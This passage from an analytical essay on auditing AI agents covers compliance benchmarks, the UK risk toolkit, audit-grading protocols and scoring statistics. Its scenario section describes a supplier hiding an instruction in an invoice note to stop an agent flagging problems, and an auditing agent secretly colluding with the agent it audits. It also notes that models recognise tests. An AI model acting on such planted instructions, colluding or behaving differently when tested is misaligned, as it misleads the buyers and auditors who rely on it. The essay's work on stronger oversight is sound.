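3. *The technical requirement.* They narrow the principle to something testable: a model should behave predictably when its input changes.
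4. *The benchmark.* One of those they chose is the BoolQ Contrast Set, in which a model answers yes-or-no questions about a short text. Small edits to the material change the correct answer.
5. *The score.* The software marks the answers and turns them into a number.

As an invented example in the style of step 4, suppose a text explains that invoices above €5,000 need a second signature. The model is asked whether an invoice of €6,000 needs one, and then whether an invoice of €4,000 does. A model that has understood the text answers yes and then no, whereas one that reacts to the general look of the question answers yes twice. If a model gets both answers right in 78 of 100 such pairs, strict scoring would give it 0.78.

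The Act doesn't define 0.78 as a pass or a fail. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, acknowledges that the word "appropriate" leaves open how far a requirement must be satisfied. The first results are now mainly of historical interest. According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), the researchers ran about 27 benchmarks on 12 leading models and found none of them fully compliant. That conclusion rested on the researchers' reading of the law, not on a finding by a court or authority.

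The tool also leaves out some of the law. *VERA* (2026), which proposes a dashboard for assessing language models under the Act, counts 18 technical requirements in COMPL-AI, of which 12 have benchmarks. The principle of human agency has no technical requirement, although the Act devotes an article to human oversight. It's hard to see how questions put to a model could measure whether the staff who supervise a hiring agent ever overrule it. Leaving the principle blank is more honest than Microsoft's method of finding a document that touches on the subject, but a buyer who looks only at an average score won't see that it's missing.

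ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI have since rebuilt *COMPL-AI*, which now has 23 benchmarks, is open to more from outsiders, and feeds a public ranking of models. The legal background may also change soon. Once CEN and CENELEC finish their standards, which will define what robustness requires, the researchers will have to redo their mapping.

COMPL-AI has no official status. The EU didn't fund it, and its developers say it isn't auditing software for legal compliance. LatticeFlow has a commercial interest in it. Sciena's *How law-abiding is AI?* names the ETH professor Martin Vechev and the chief executive, Petar Tsankov, among the company's founders. LatticeFlow AI's *Turn Regulations into Evidence-Based Compliance*, a page advertising the company's compliance services, tells customers about COMPL-AI and adds that the EU's AI Office welcomed it.

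LatticeFlow's commercial interest differs from Microsoft's. It sells help with compliance and gains when customers worry, so finding that no model fully complied was good advertising. It therefore had more reason to be strict than lenient in that first round. That incentive would reverse if model developers paid it to improve their scores. The code and benchmarks are public, so outsiders could check for either bias.

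### Inspect leaves the questions to the user

COMPL-AI now runs on Inspect, software released in May 2024 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. TechRepublic's *U.K. Government Introduces AI Self-Assessment Tool* describes Inspect as a free, open-source platform for evaluating what new models know, how well they reason and what they can do autonomously. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, credits Inspect with spreading consistent safety tests to other countries.

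A user gives Inspect a set of test cases, a procedure for putting them to the model and a rule for marking the answers. Inspect runs the cases and records what happens. The British government wrote this software, but it wrote the cases and the marking rule only if the user picks one of the government's own tests.

A seller could load 500 tidy invoices from regular suppliers into Inspect, the British government's software, and report that its agent got 99% right. The wholesaler could test the same agent on 500 of its own invoices, including duplicates, smudged scans and a few doctored ones, and get 85%. Both could truthfully say they had used Inspect, so buyers who see "tested with Inspect" on a sales page still need to know what the test contained.

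Shared software is valuable because it makes results easier to recheck. If the seller provides its test cases and scoring rule, a second assessor can repeat the test on the same software, and a large gap between the two results can't be due to differences in the software. Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so the assessor would have to run the test several times to tell a real gap from chance.

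### The UK toolkit and its 25-point scale

The UK government published its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* for its own departments on 8 September 2026. It contains lists of questions, a workbook for scoring risks and suggestions for reducing them. A project team rates each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then multiplies the two ratings to get a score. The toolkit gives bands to guide the ratings. For example, a chance below 5% is a likelihood of 1 and a chance of 20% to 50% is a 3, while a loss of £50,000 to £200,000 is an impact of 3 and a loss of more than £1 million is a 5.

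Anyone can follow this arithmetic, but it can mislead:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19% chance of losing £190,000 | 2 | 3 | 6 | £36,100 |
| 21% chance of losing £210,000 | 3 | 4 | 12 | £44,100 |
| 60% chance of losing £100,000 | 4 | 3 | 12 | £60,000 |
| 4% chance of losing £50 million | 1 | 5 | 5 | £2,000,000 |

The first two risks are nearly the same, yet one scores twice as high as the other. The last is by far the worst but gets the lowest score. Teams may weight some categories of risk more heavily than others, but that wouldn't help here because all four risks are financial. The government had no product to promote when it chose this scale, so a conflict of interest doesn't explain the fault. Risk managers have used such grids for decades because they are simple, and a public author can copy a poor method as easily as a company can.

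The team that runs the project also scores it, so this is a first-party assessment, and the state is in the same position as Microsoft with its own toolkit. The department decides how much risk it will accept, ideally with its board's approval. In the sample scale, the boldest level of legal risk includes projects that would probably lose a court challenge, as long as the benefits could be exceptional. Departments should replace these samples with their own levels, which could be stricter or looser. The government encourages them to share their risk logs with a central team but doesn't require it.

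The toolkit does recommend attacks by outside experts and tests by people "independent from the AI project team". As Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, it doesn't specify how independent they must be, so colleagues from another team might qualify. It also doesn't explain how strong a log is as evidence. Firmer rules would need enough qualified outsiders, whose numbers the UK government hopes to build up under its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

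### A program that marks questionnaires

The Cloud Security Alliance, the industry association that lists AIUC-1 in its registry, has long published cloud providers' answers to its standard security questionnaire. Since 2025 it has also offered Valid-AI-ted, which uses a language model to score these self-assessments. A provider with a poor score can revise its answers and resubmit them.

Having a program mark providers' answers is better than filing them unread. Even a crude automatic reader might have stopped Energy Star from certifying a petrol-powered alarm clock. But the program marks only what the provider wrote. If the seller of the invoice agent explains clearly that it logs every call through its gateway, the answer deserves a good mark, even though it omits the 200 actions that bypass the gateway.

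Repeated attempts also favour the provider. Suppose that a mediocre set of answers has a 20% chance of passing on each attempt, because the language model marking it isn't perfectly consistent. After five attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Bond issuers gained in the same way by asking several rating agencies. The alliance could reduce the problem by publishing the number of attempts beside the score, but the cloud providers among its members may not welcome the idea, since they both fund the association and fill in the questionnaires.

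### Where public authors fall short

Public bodies are often criticized as slow, and the record partly supports this. In June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT appeared, AI Verify's toolkit still couldn't test a language model. Project Moonshot followed in May 2024 and an updated checklist in May 2025. The UK government opened a consultation on another self-assessment tool, its *AI Management Essentials tool* (2024), in November 2024 and published its response 15 months later. AIUC would have revised its standard five times in that period. But Singapore released its kit for agents only nine months after its kit for chatbots and similar applications, which had left agents to future work. A small agency that issues guidance can evidently move much faster than a European committee that writes standards with legal effect.

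Political control is harder to fix, and the White House's instructions to NIST are not the only example. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias. Governments also want to attract AI business. Chee describes Singapore's kit as one of several recent tools meant to build the country's reputation as a testbed for AI safety, and firms that want to become accredited testers must show a commitment to doing business there. A government that wants this business might hesitate to publish a test that its most important investors would fail.

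An open licence offers some protection against this. If a minister told the institute to stop testing for bias, the ministry couldn't withdraw the copies of Inspect that others already have, and COMPL-AI's own bias benchmarks could still run on those copies. A published checklist is equally hard to withdraw. But users would lose the updates, and an AI safety test doesn't stay useful for long without them.

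The most serious limit is access. Researchers can run questions on any model that its developer sells or gives away, so they rank models. They have no such access to the agent that pays a wholesaler's bills. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the AI Verify Foundation's report on Singapore's 2025 testing pilot, notes that much of the work on AI testing concerns the safety of the underlying models, not the reliability of complete applications.

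A model's accuracy can differ a great deal from that of the agent built on it. Suppose a model chooses the right next step 99% of the time, and paying an invoice takes ten steps. If the errors are independent, the agent gets all ten steps right about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). Roughly 96 of every 1,000 invoices would contain an error, although the model would rank very high on a public benchmark. Checks at the end, such as a rule against paying more than the order, might catch most of the 96, or a poor connection to the order system might add another 50. A benchmark of the model alone can't distinguish these cases.

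More than 30 organisations took part in Singapore's pilot, in which companies that used AI let specialist firms test their real applications. All of them had volunteered, so the pilot could show how such testing works but not how agents perform in general. Companies with poorly performing agents would probably have stayed away. A public body that wants to test those agents as well needs a legal right to access them.

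## What independent measurement requires

A legal right of access lets an assessor examine the agent but doesn't make the assessor independent. The White House accord didn't define "independent", which Desai complained about, although a workable definition was already public. Eleven days before the accord was signed, more than 100 researchers and practitioners had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of organisations that evaluate AI. Under its conditions, AI companies may not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them. Evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings. The letter also asks companies to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it harder for companies to drop an unwelcome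 opinion, as bond issuers could.

These are sensible conditions for the assessor, but they don't cover the tool. The outside firm that ran the seller's scoring program for the wholesaler would have met them all, and it still scored an agent at 100% when the agent had logged only 80% of its actions.

### Three grades for one audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander published their protocol in September 2026. It grades an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, on the evidence, and on the substrate, their term for the components an AI system depends on, such as its model, tools, guardrails and hosting. The substrate matters because assessors increasingly use AI to check AI, and two agents built on the same model tend to miss the same things.

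| Grade | Party: who the auditor is | Substrate: what the auditor's AI shares with the agent | Evidence: who could falsify it undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, guardrails or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or provider, who control the logs |
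| 2 | A separate firm that the audited party pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, if it invents a record before an outside witness secures it |
| 3 | Someone whom a third party appoints and pays | No AI component, and anyone can repeat the fixed-rule checks | Only someone who breaks into the protected computing environment |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades, because a vendor that wants an undeserved pass needs only one weak point. If the seller won't disclose which components its agent uses, the substrate grade can't exceed 1.

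Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this to an agent that, much like the wholesaler's, matches invoices with orders and delivery receipts and flags exceptions. They consider four faults: a supplier hides an instruction in a note to stop the agent from flagging a problem, a duplicate invoice arrives with altered payee details, an operator edits the log afterwards, or the auditing agent secretly cooperates with the agent it audits.

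Suppose the company's internal audit team checks the agent with a second agent on the same model, using the provider's logs. The hidden instruction that fooled the first agent will probably fool the second, and an operator who can rewrite the logs can do so without leaving a trace. The grades are 1, 0 and 1, so the overall grade is 0, the same as if the agent had reported on itself. An outside firm could instead use another vendor's model and a simple rule engine that compares each invoice with its order and receipt. The rule engine would catch the duplicate invoice every time. If an outside witness also holds a fingerprint of the log, any later edit can be detected.

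Ghanem and Al-Bander then attach assumed probabilities to the grades, and calculate each audit's chance of finding and reporting the fault it is worst at catching:

| Audit | Party, substrate, evidence | Overall grade | Chance for the worst fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports on itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Internal team, same model, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 9% |
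| Internal team, different AI, protected records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 52% |
| Outside firm, different AI, protected records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77% |
| Regulator's auditor, different AI, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |

On these figures, an internal team with good tools beats an outside firm that uses the agent's own model. That is a useful warning to buyers who think any outside firm is good enough, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the model, an outside firm paid by the audited company reports 90% of the faults it finds. Under Gujarat's old rules, auditors paid by the companies they audited reported only about 15 of every 44 illegal smoke readings, or 34%. Using 34% in the model lowers the outside firm's result from 77% to 29%, below the internal team's 52%, which assumes that internal staff report 60% of the faults they find. Smoke readings aren't AI faults, but the comparison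 suggests that Ghanem and Al-Bander underrate the effect of who pays.

Graders can also score more generously than their own scale allows. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the EU's notified bodies a 3 for "party", but their scale, as worded, gives a 2 to a body that the provider pays.

They acknowledge that the grades do not measure whether an audit is well designed, writing that "a high grade on a badly designed audit buys only well-attested irrelevance". They also note that no list of software components would reveal an error in the specification shared by the person who wrote the check and the person who configured the agent. The seller's definition of an "action" as a call through the gateway is an error of this kind. As a partial remedy, the protocol requires each important record to state which cases it covers and excludes. If the log had been labelled "gateway calls only", the outside firm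 would have known to ask about the other 200 actions.

### Equity, revenue and access

The protocol gives the same grade to every outside firm that the audited company pays, but such firms differ a great deal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes more detailed rules for auditors of the most advanced AI developers. Lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and other team members should disclose theirs. The rule is looser for the others because many experts hold such shares, and excluding them all could leave too few auditors.

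An auditor should also avoid depending on one client for a material part of its revenue. Other professions usually set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that this would work for frontier AI. A firm whose clients all pay the same needs at least seven of them to keep each below 15%. If ten developers needed auditors, only one firm could meet that limit, and it would have a monopoly. Auditors could avoid this by earning most of their revenue elsewhere, or the limit could be higher. Auditors of ordinary agents don't have this problem, because agent vendors far outnumber frontier developers.

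An auditor needs, at minimum, to be able to send the model many queries. For more assurance, the auditor also needs evidence such as the model's internal workings, versions without safety guardrails, incident reports, meeting notes and interviews with staff. Tests should run where the company can't watch them, so that it can't prepare for the next round. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. TÜV Rheinland could have applied this rule to PIP if it had asked for access. The wholesaler's auditor would need a copy of the invoice agent with its actual rules and connections, and payment records straight from the bank.

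Brundage and colleagues also say that an auditor's payment must not depend on the result, but that this isn't enough because the auditor still wants to be hired again. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models in which auditors don't depend directly on the company they audit. Gujarat's central pool is one such model. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a similar intermediary to handle accreditation and funding for AI evaluators. Under the accord, by contrast, each company hires its own auditor.

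Many of the people who write these proposals stand to benefit from them. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists among its co-authors Rajiv Dattani of AIUC and staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models. They know the work better than almost anyone, but a rule requiring every developer to have an auditor would bring such organisations business. Ghanem and Al-Bander disclose a similar risk in their paper and address it by specifying their scale so that others can apply it without them.

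### What disclosure rules miss

The AI Evaluator Forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues call the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. It runs to about 19 pages, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). The standard bars the developer from controlling the evaluator organisationally or financially and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Its checklist covers whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor.

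Bak-Coleman mainly criticizes the word "simultaneously", which lets an evaluator who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, truthfully answer no. In an assessment of Anthropic published in November 2026, METR recorded "No" although one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job. METR seems to have been open about the talks, since Bak-Coleman links to its own disclosures, but a reader who saw only the checklist would have missed them. Scientific journals also ask about the recent past. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission.

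AEF-1 also requires an evaluator to disclose any shares held in it by a competitor of the company it evaluates, but doesn't expressly bar the competitor from controlling it. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire or still holds the stake. But a competitor's stake could make an assessor too harsh, just as other conflicts of interest could make it too lenient.

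Longer cooling-off periods would close the first gap but reduce the available expertise. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a recent employee work on a narrow technical question as a subcontractor but not lead the audit. That compromise seems reasonable, provided the lead auditor does more than sign off. In any case, adding "in the past four years, or in talks to" to a disclosure checklist would take almost no effort.

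It also matters what companies hire outsiders to do. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, says that some third-party assessments are a way to add expertise or staff during busy periods of testing and are less about evaluating safety claims. This work is useful, but a company that advertised it as an independent check would be misleading people.

### Testing the test

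A fully independent assessor can still apply a bad test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential risks, or do more to protect AI companies than people. It cites New York's audits of hiring software as an example.

Few developers of compliance tools publish evidence that their tools work. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) makes such evidence one of five design requirements for an assessment method, alongside clear instructions, concrete recommendations, and coverage of both process and outcomes.

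*Validity* is whether the score measures what it is supposed to measure. If agents with an A make as many payment errors as agents with a D, the grade isn't a valid measure of payment accuracy, however carefully it was calculated.

*Agreement between assessors* is whether two people who apply the tool to the same agent get the same result. The raw percentage can mislead. Suppose two assessors each pass 90 of 100 agents. Even if they chose at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Statisticians therefore often use Cohen's kappa:

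kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If the two assessors agree on 88% of the agents, kappa is 0.06 ÷ 0.18, or 0.33, which is much less impressive than 88%.

AI assessors need particular care here. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth

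n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, nine judges are worth 1.8, and a thousand are still worth less than two. A vendor that advertises the unanimous approval of nine AI models has much less to show than it seems.

The most direct check is to test the tool on *known faults*. Someone builds agents with deliberate defects, mixes them with sound ones, and counts how many of the defective ones the tool catches. Microsoft's basic mode would fail, because it gives an A to an installation with no rules. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose this kind of experiment to replace their own assumed numbers with measurements. The test needs a fair number of agents, since a tool that catches 10 of 20 faulty ones could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

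Testing a tool on agents without faults matters too, because a tool that fails every agent will catch every fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want detection rates and false alarm rates reported together. They mention a verification company that tested its instrument in 2,940 evaluations, published a detection limit for each type of fault and had no false alarms in 60 clean cases. With only 60 cases, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%. The company was also testing its own product, but it lets outsiders repeat a sample of the checks.

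*Version control* means reporting each score with the versions of the tool, the test set and the agent. If a tool becomes stricter in April, an unchanged agent that scored 94 in March might score 85, and a buyer comparing two sellers could draw the wrong conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to list the conditions they rest on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop a level when these change materially. The record should also show what was actually running. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a package of guardrails that shipped with most of its rules silently unloaded, so users could not tell from its name and version number that rules were missing.

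A *public record of errors* would list the mistakes people find in the tool, the scores they affected and the date of each correction. Without one, an agent that got an A because of a bug keeps that grade. The wrong total in Microsoft's scorecard would be a typical entry.

### A compliance tool against two human assessors

Bhaladhare (2026) did some of this testing in *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington. Bhaladhare built a tool in which a language model reads a company's evidence and scores 30 controls from 0 to 5. The controls come from NIST's framework, ISO standards and OWASP's list of risks for language models. The tool gave three invented companies with weak, middling and strong governance scores of 23%, 33% and 71%. A graduate student with audit experience and a compliance professional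 scored the same 90 controls, 30 for each company, without seeing the tool's scores.

The two assessors gave identical scores on 65 of the 90 controls, or 72.2%. The tool agreed with their consensus on 73, or 81.1%, which Bhaladhare calls strong calibration for a first-pass instrument. The second rate uses a looser standard, so it doesn't show that the tool agreed with the assessors more than they agreed with each other. The consensus is the average of the two human scores, and the tool counted as agreeing if it came within half a point. If one assessor gave a 3 and the other a 4, the tool agreed with the consensus by giving either score. The assessors differed by exactly one point on 23 controls. On the 65 controls where they gave the same score, the tool matched them on at most 50, or 77%, judging by the mismatches that the thesis describes.

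The agreement rate may overstate how well the tool performs. In the comparison for the strong company, the tool gave a 4 to 29 of the 30 controls, and the compliance professional gave a 4 to 22. A program that gave every control a 4 would therefore have matched that assessor 73% of the time. The tool's average in this comparison is 4.03 out of 5, or 81%. The headline score of 71% fits a lower average, 3.57, which includes very low marks for controls where the operator hadn't uploaded the right evidence. The agreement rate appears to be based on the higher set of scores. The assessors also saw the score ranges that Bhaladhare expected for each company, which could have pulled both of them towards the same answers.

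The disagreements are more informative than the rates. For the weak company, the only evidence of adversarial testing was an unsupported statement that it took place. The tool gave this a 1 and both people gave it a 3. A purchasing manager might well prefer the tool's score, so agreement with people doesn't prove that a score is right. Bhaladhare also deliberately submitted the wrong type of document as evidence of privacy protection, and the tool gave it a 3, one point more than either person did. At first, the tool couldn't read Word files, which lowered three scores until Bhaladhare fixed the bug.

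One person designed the tool, invented the companies, wrote their evidence and ran the sessions, which is normal for a master's thesis. The thesis reports its bugs and disagreements in more detail than vendors usually do. But because the companies are fictional, the experiment can't show whether companies with high scores have safer AI.

### When vendors know the test

Suppose 20 of 100 agents don't meet the standard. A tool catches half of those 20 and wrongly fails 5% of the 80 compliant ones, so it fails 14 agents and passes 86, of which 10 are non-compliant. A buyer who picks any agent at random has a 20% chance of getting a non-compliant one. Picking at random only from agents that passed lowers that chance to 11.6%, a modest benefit.

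Now suppose the vendors study the published test and adjust their agents to pass it without fixing the underlying problems. The tool catches only 10% of the bad agents:

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant agents that fail | 10 | 2 |
| Compliant agents that fail | 4 | 4 |
| Agents that pass | 86 | 94 |
| Non-compliant agents among those that pass | 10 (11.6%) | 18 (19.1%) |

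A pass is now almost worthless, since 19.1% of the agents that pass are bad, compared with 20% of all agents. But the pass rate has risen from 86% to 94%, so an industry association could present the change as progress. Most of the agents that fail are now good ones, perhaps because their vendors didn't study the test. To cut the share of bad agents among the passes to 5%, the tool would have to catch 16 of the 20 bad agents.

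Recent AI models also often recognise a test when they meet one, so a pass may not predict how an agent behaves in use.

The usual defence against tuning is to keep the test items secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme that evaluates models on blind datasets. According to UK AISI, the institute that wrote Inspect, its Canadian counterpart recommends that evaluators publish a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive material such as datasets on cyberattacks. Withholding such material prevents both misuse and contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data.

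Secrecy makes a test's errors harder to find. For example, outsiders found the errors in Microsoft's scorecard only by reading it. The author of a secret test could make it too easy or get it wrong, and nobody would know. Publishing the scoring rules and retired test items, while regularly replacing the current ones, keeps most of the benefits of both secrecy and openness. An independent reviewer could inspect the current items in confidence. Periodic trials on agents with known faults would also reveal a fall in the detection rate from 50% to 10%, which would not show in the pass rate.

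### The price of independence

Few people are available to do this work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Governments have begun to respond, and the UK has a roadmap for building up the profession. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the EU, has published a best-practice document for third-party evaluators.

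The shortage of experts is a much better argument against auditing every agent than against independent authorship of the tools. If 5,000 agents each needed an assessor for two weeks, the audits would take 10,000 weeks, or around 200 years of work. A dozen experts could write and validate a tool in six months, or six years of work in total, and all 5,000 vendors could then run it. Some vendors would cheat, so assessors would still have to recheck a random sample. But scarce experts probably do more good by writing the test and checking the results than by collecting screenshots.

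Confidentiality is manageable. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where a small team examines secret documents under controlled conditions, and suggest that auditors use monitored devices or work on the company's premises. Privacy is harder to protect, because better evidence means keeping more records for longer, and an invoice agent's records contain suppliers' names and bank details. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest making tamper-proof only the records that the audit's conclusion depends on.

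Small firms have the strongest complaint. A €20,000 audit is 0.1% of annual sales for a company that sells €20 million and 4% for one that sells €500,000. If every vendor had to buy one, some small vendors would leave the market and the large ones would gain. Requirements can instead rise with risk. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest placeholder minimums of grade 1 on all three scales for low-risk agents, grade 2 on all three for high-risk ones, and grades 3, 2 and 3 for safety-critical ones. Under these minimums, an internal team could assess the invoice agent, but in Ghanem and Al-Bander's model a grade 1 audit would never catch an operator who edits the logs. A free, validated public tool would help small firms more than an exemption, because it would let them show buyers a meaningful score.

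The remaining drawback is losing the vendors' knowledge of how their agents fail and their ability to build evaluations cheaply, since they already have the model and the engineers.

Vendors can supply evidence without setting the pass mark. Suppose the maker of an invoice agent hands over 300 cases in which it failed. The compliance tool's author can draw 100 of them at random and add 100 from other sources, because the vendor may have fixed the cases it chose to share. The vendor can still withhold its worst cases, but the other sources may cover some of them. If the vendor also sets the pass mark, it doesn't need to hide any failures because it can decide they are acceptable.

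A pass mark is a judgment about how much loss is tolerable, and the vendor often doesn't bear that loss. If the wholesaler pays €10 million of invoices a year and the agent gets 2% of that wrong, €200,000 goes to the wrong place or in the wrong amount. A vendor that disclaims liability might consider 98% excellent, while the wholesaler might want 99.8%. The vendor may also know that no agent on the market reaches 99.8%, and whoever sets the mark should hear that and check it by testing a few agents.
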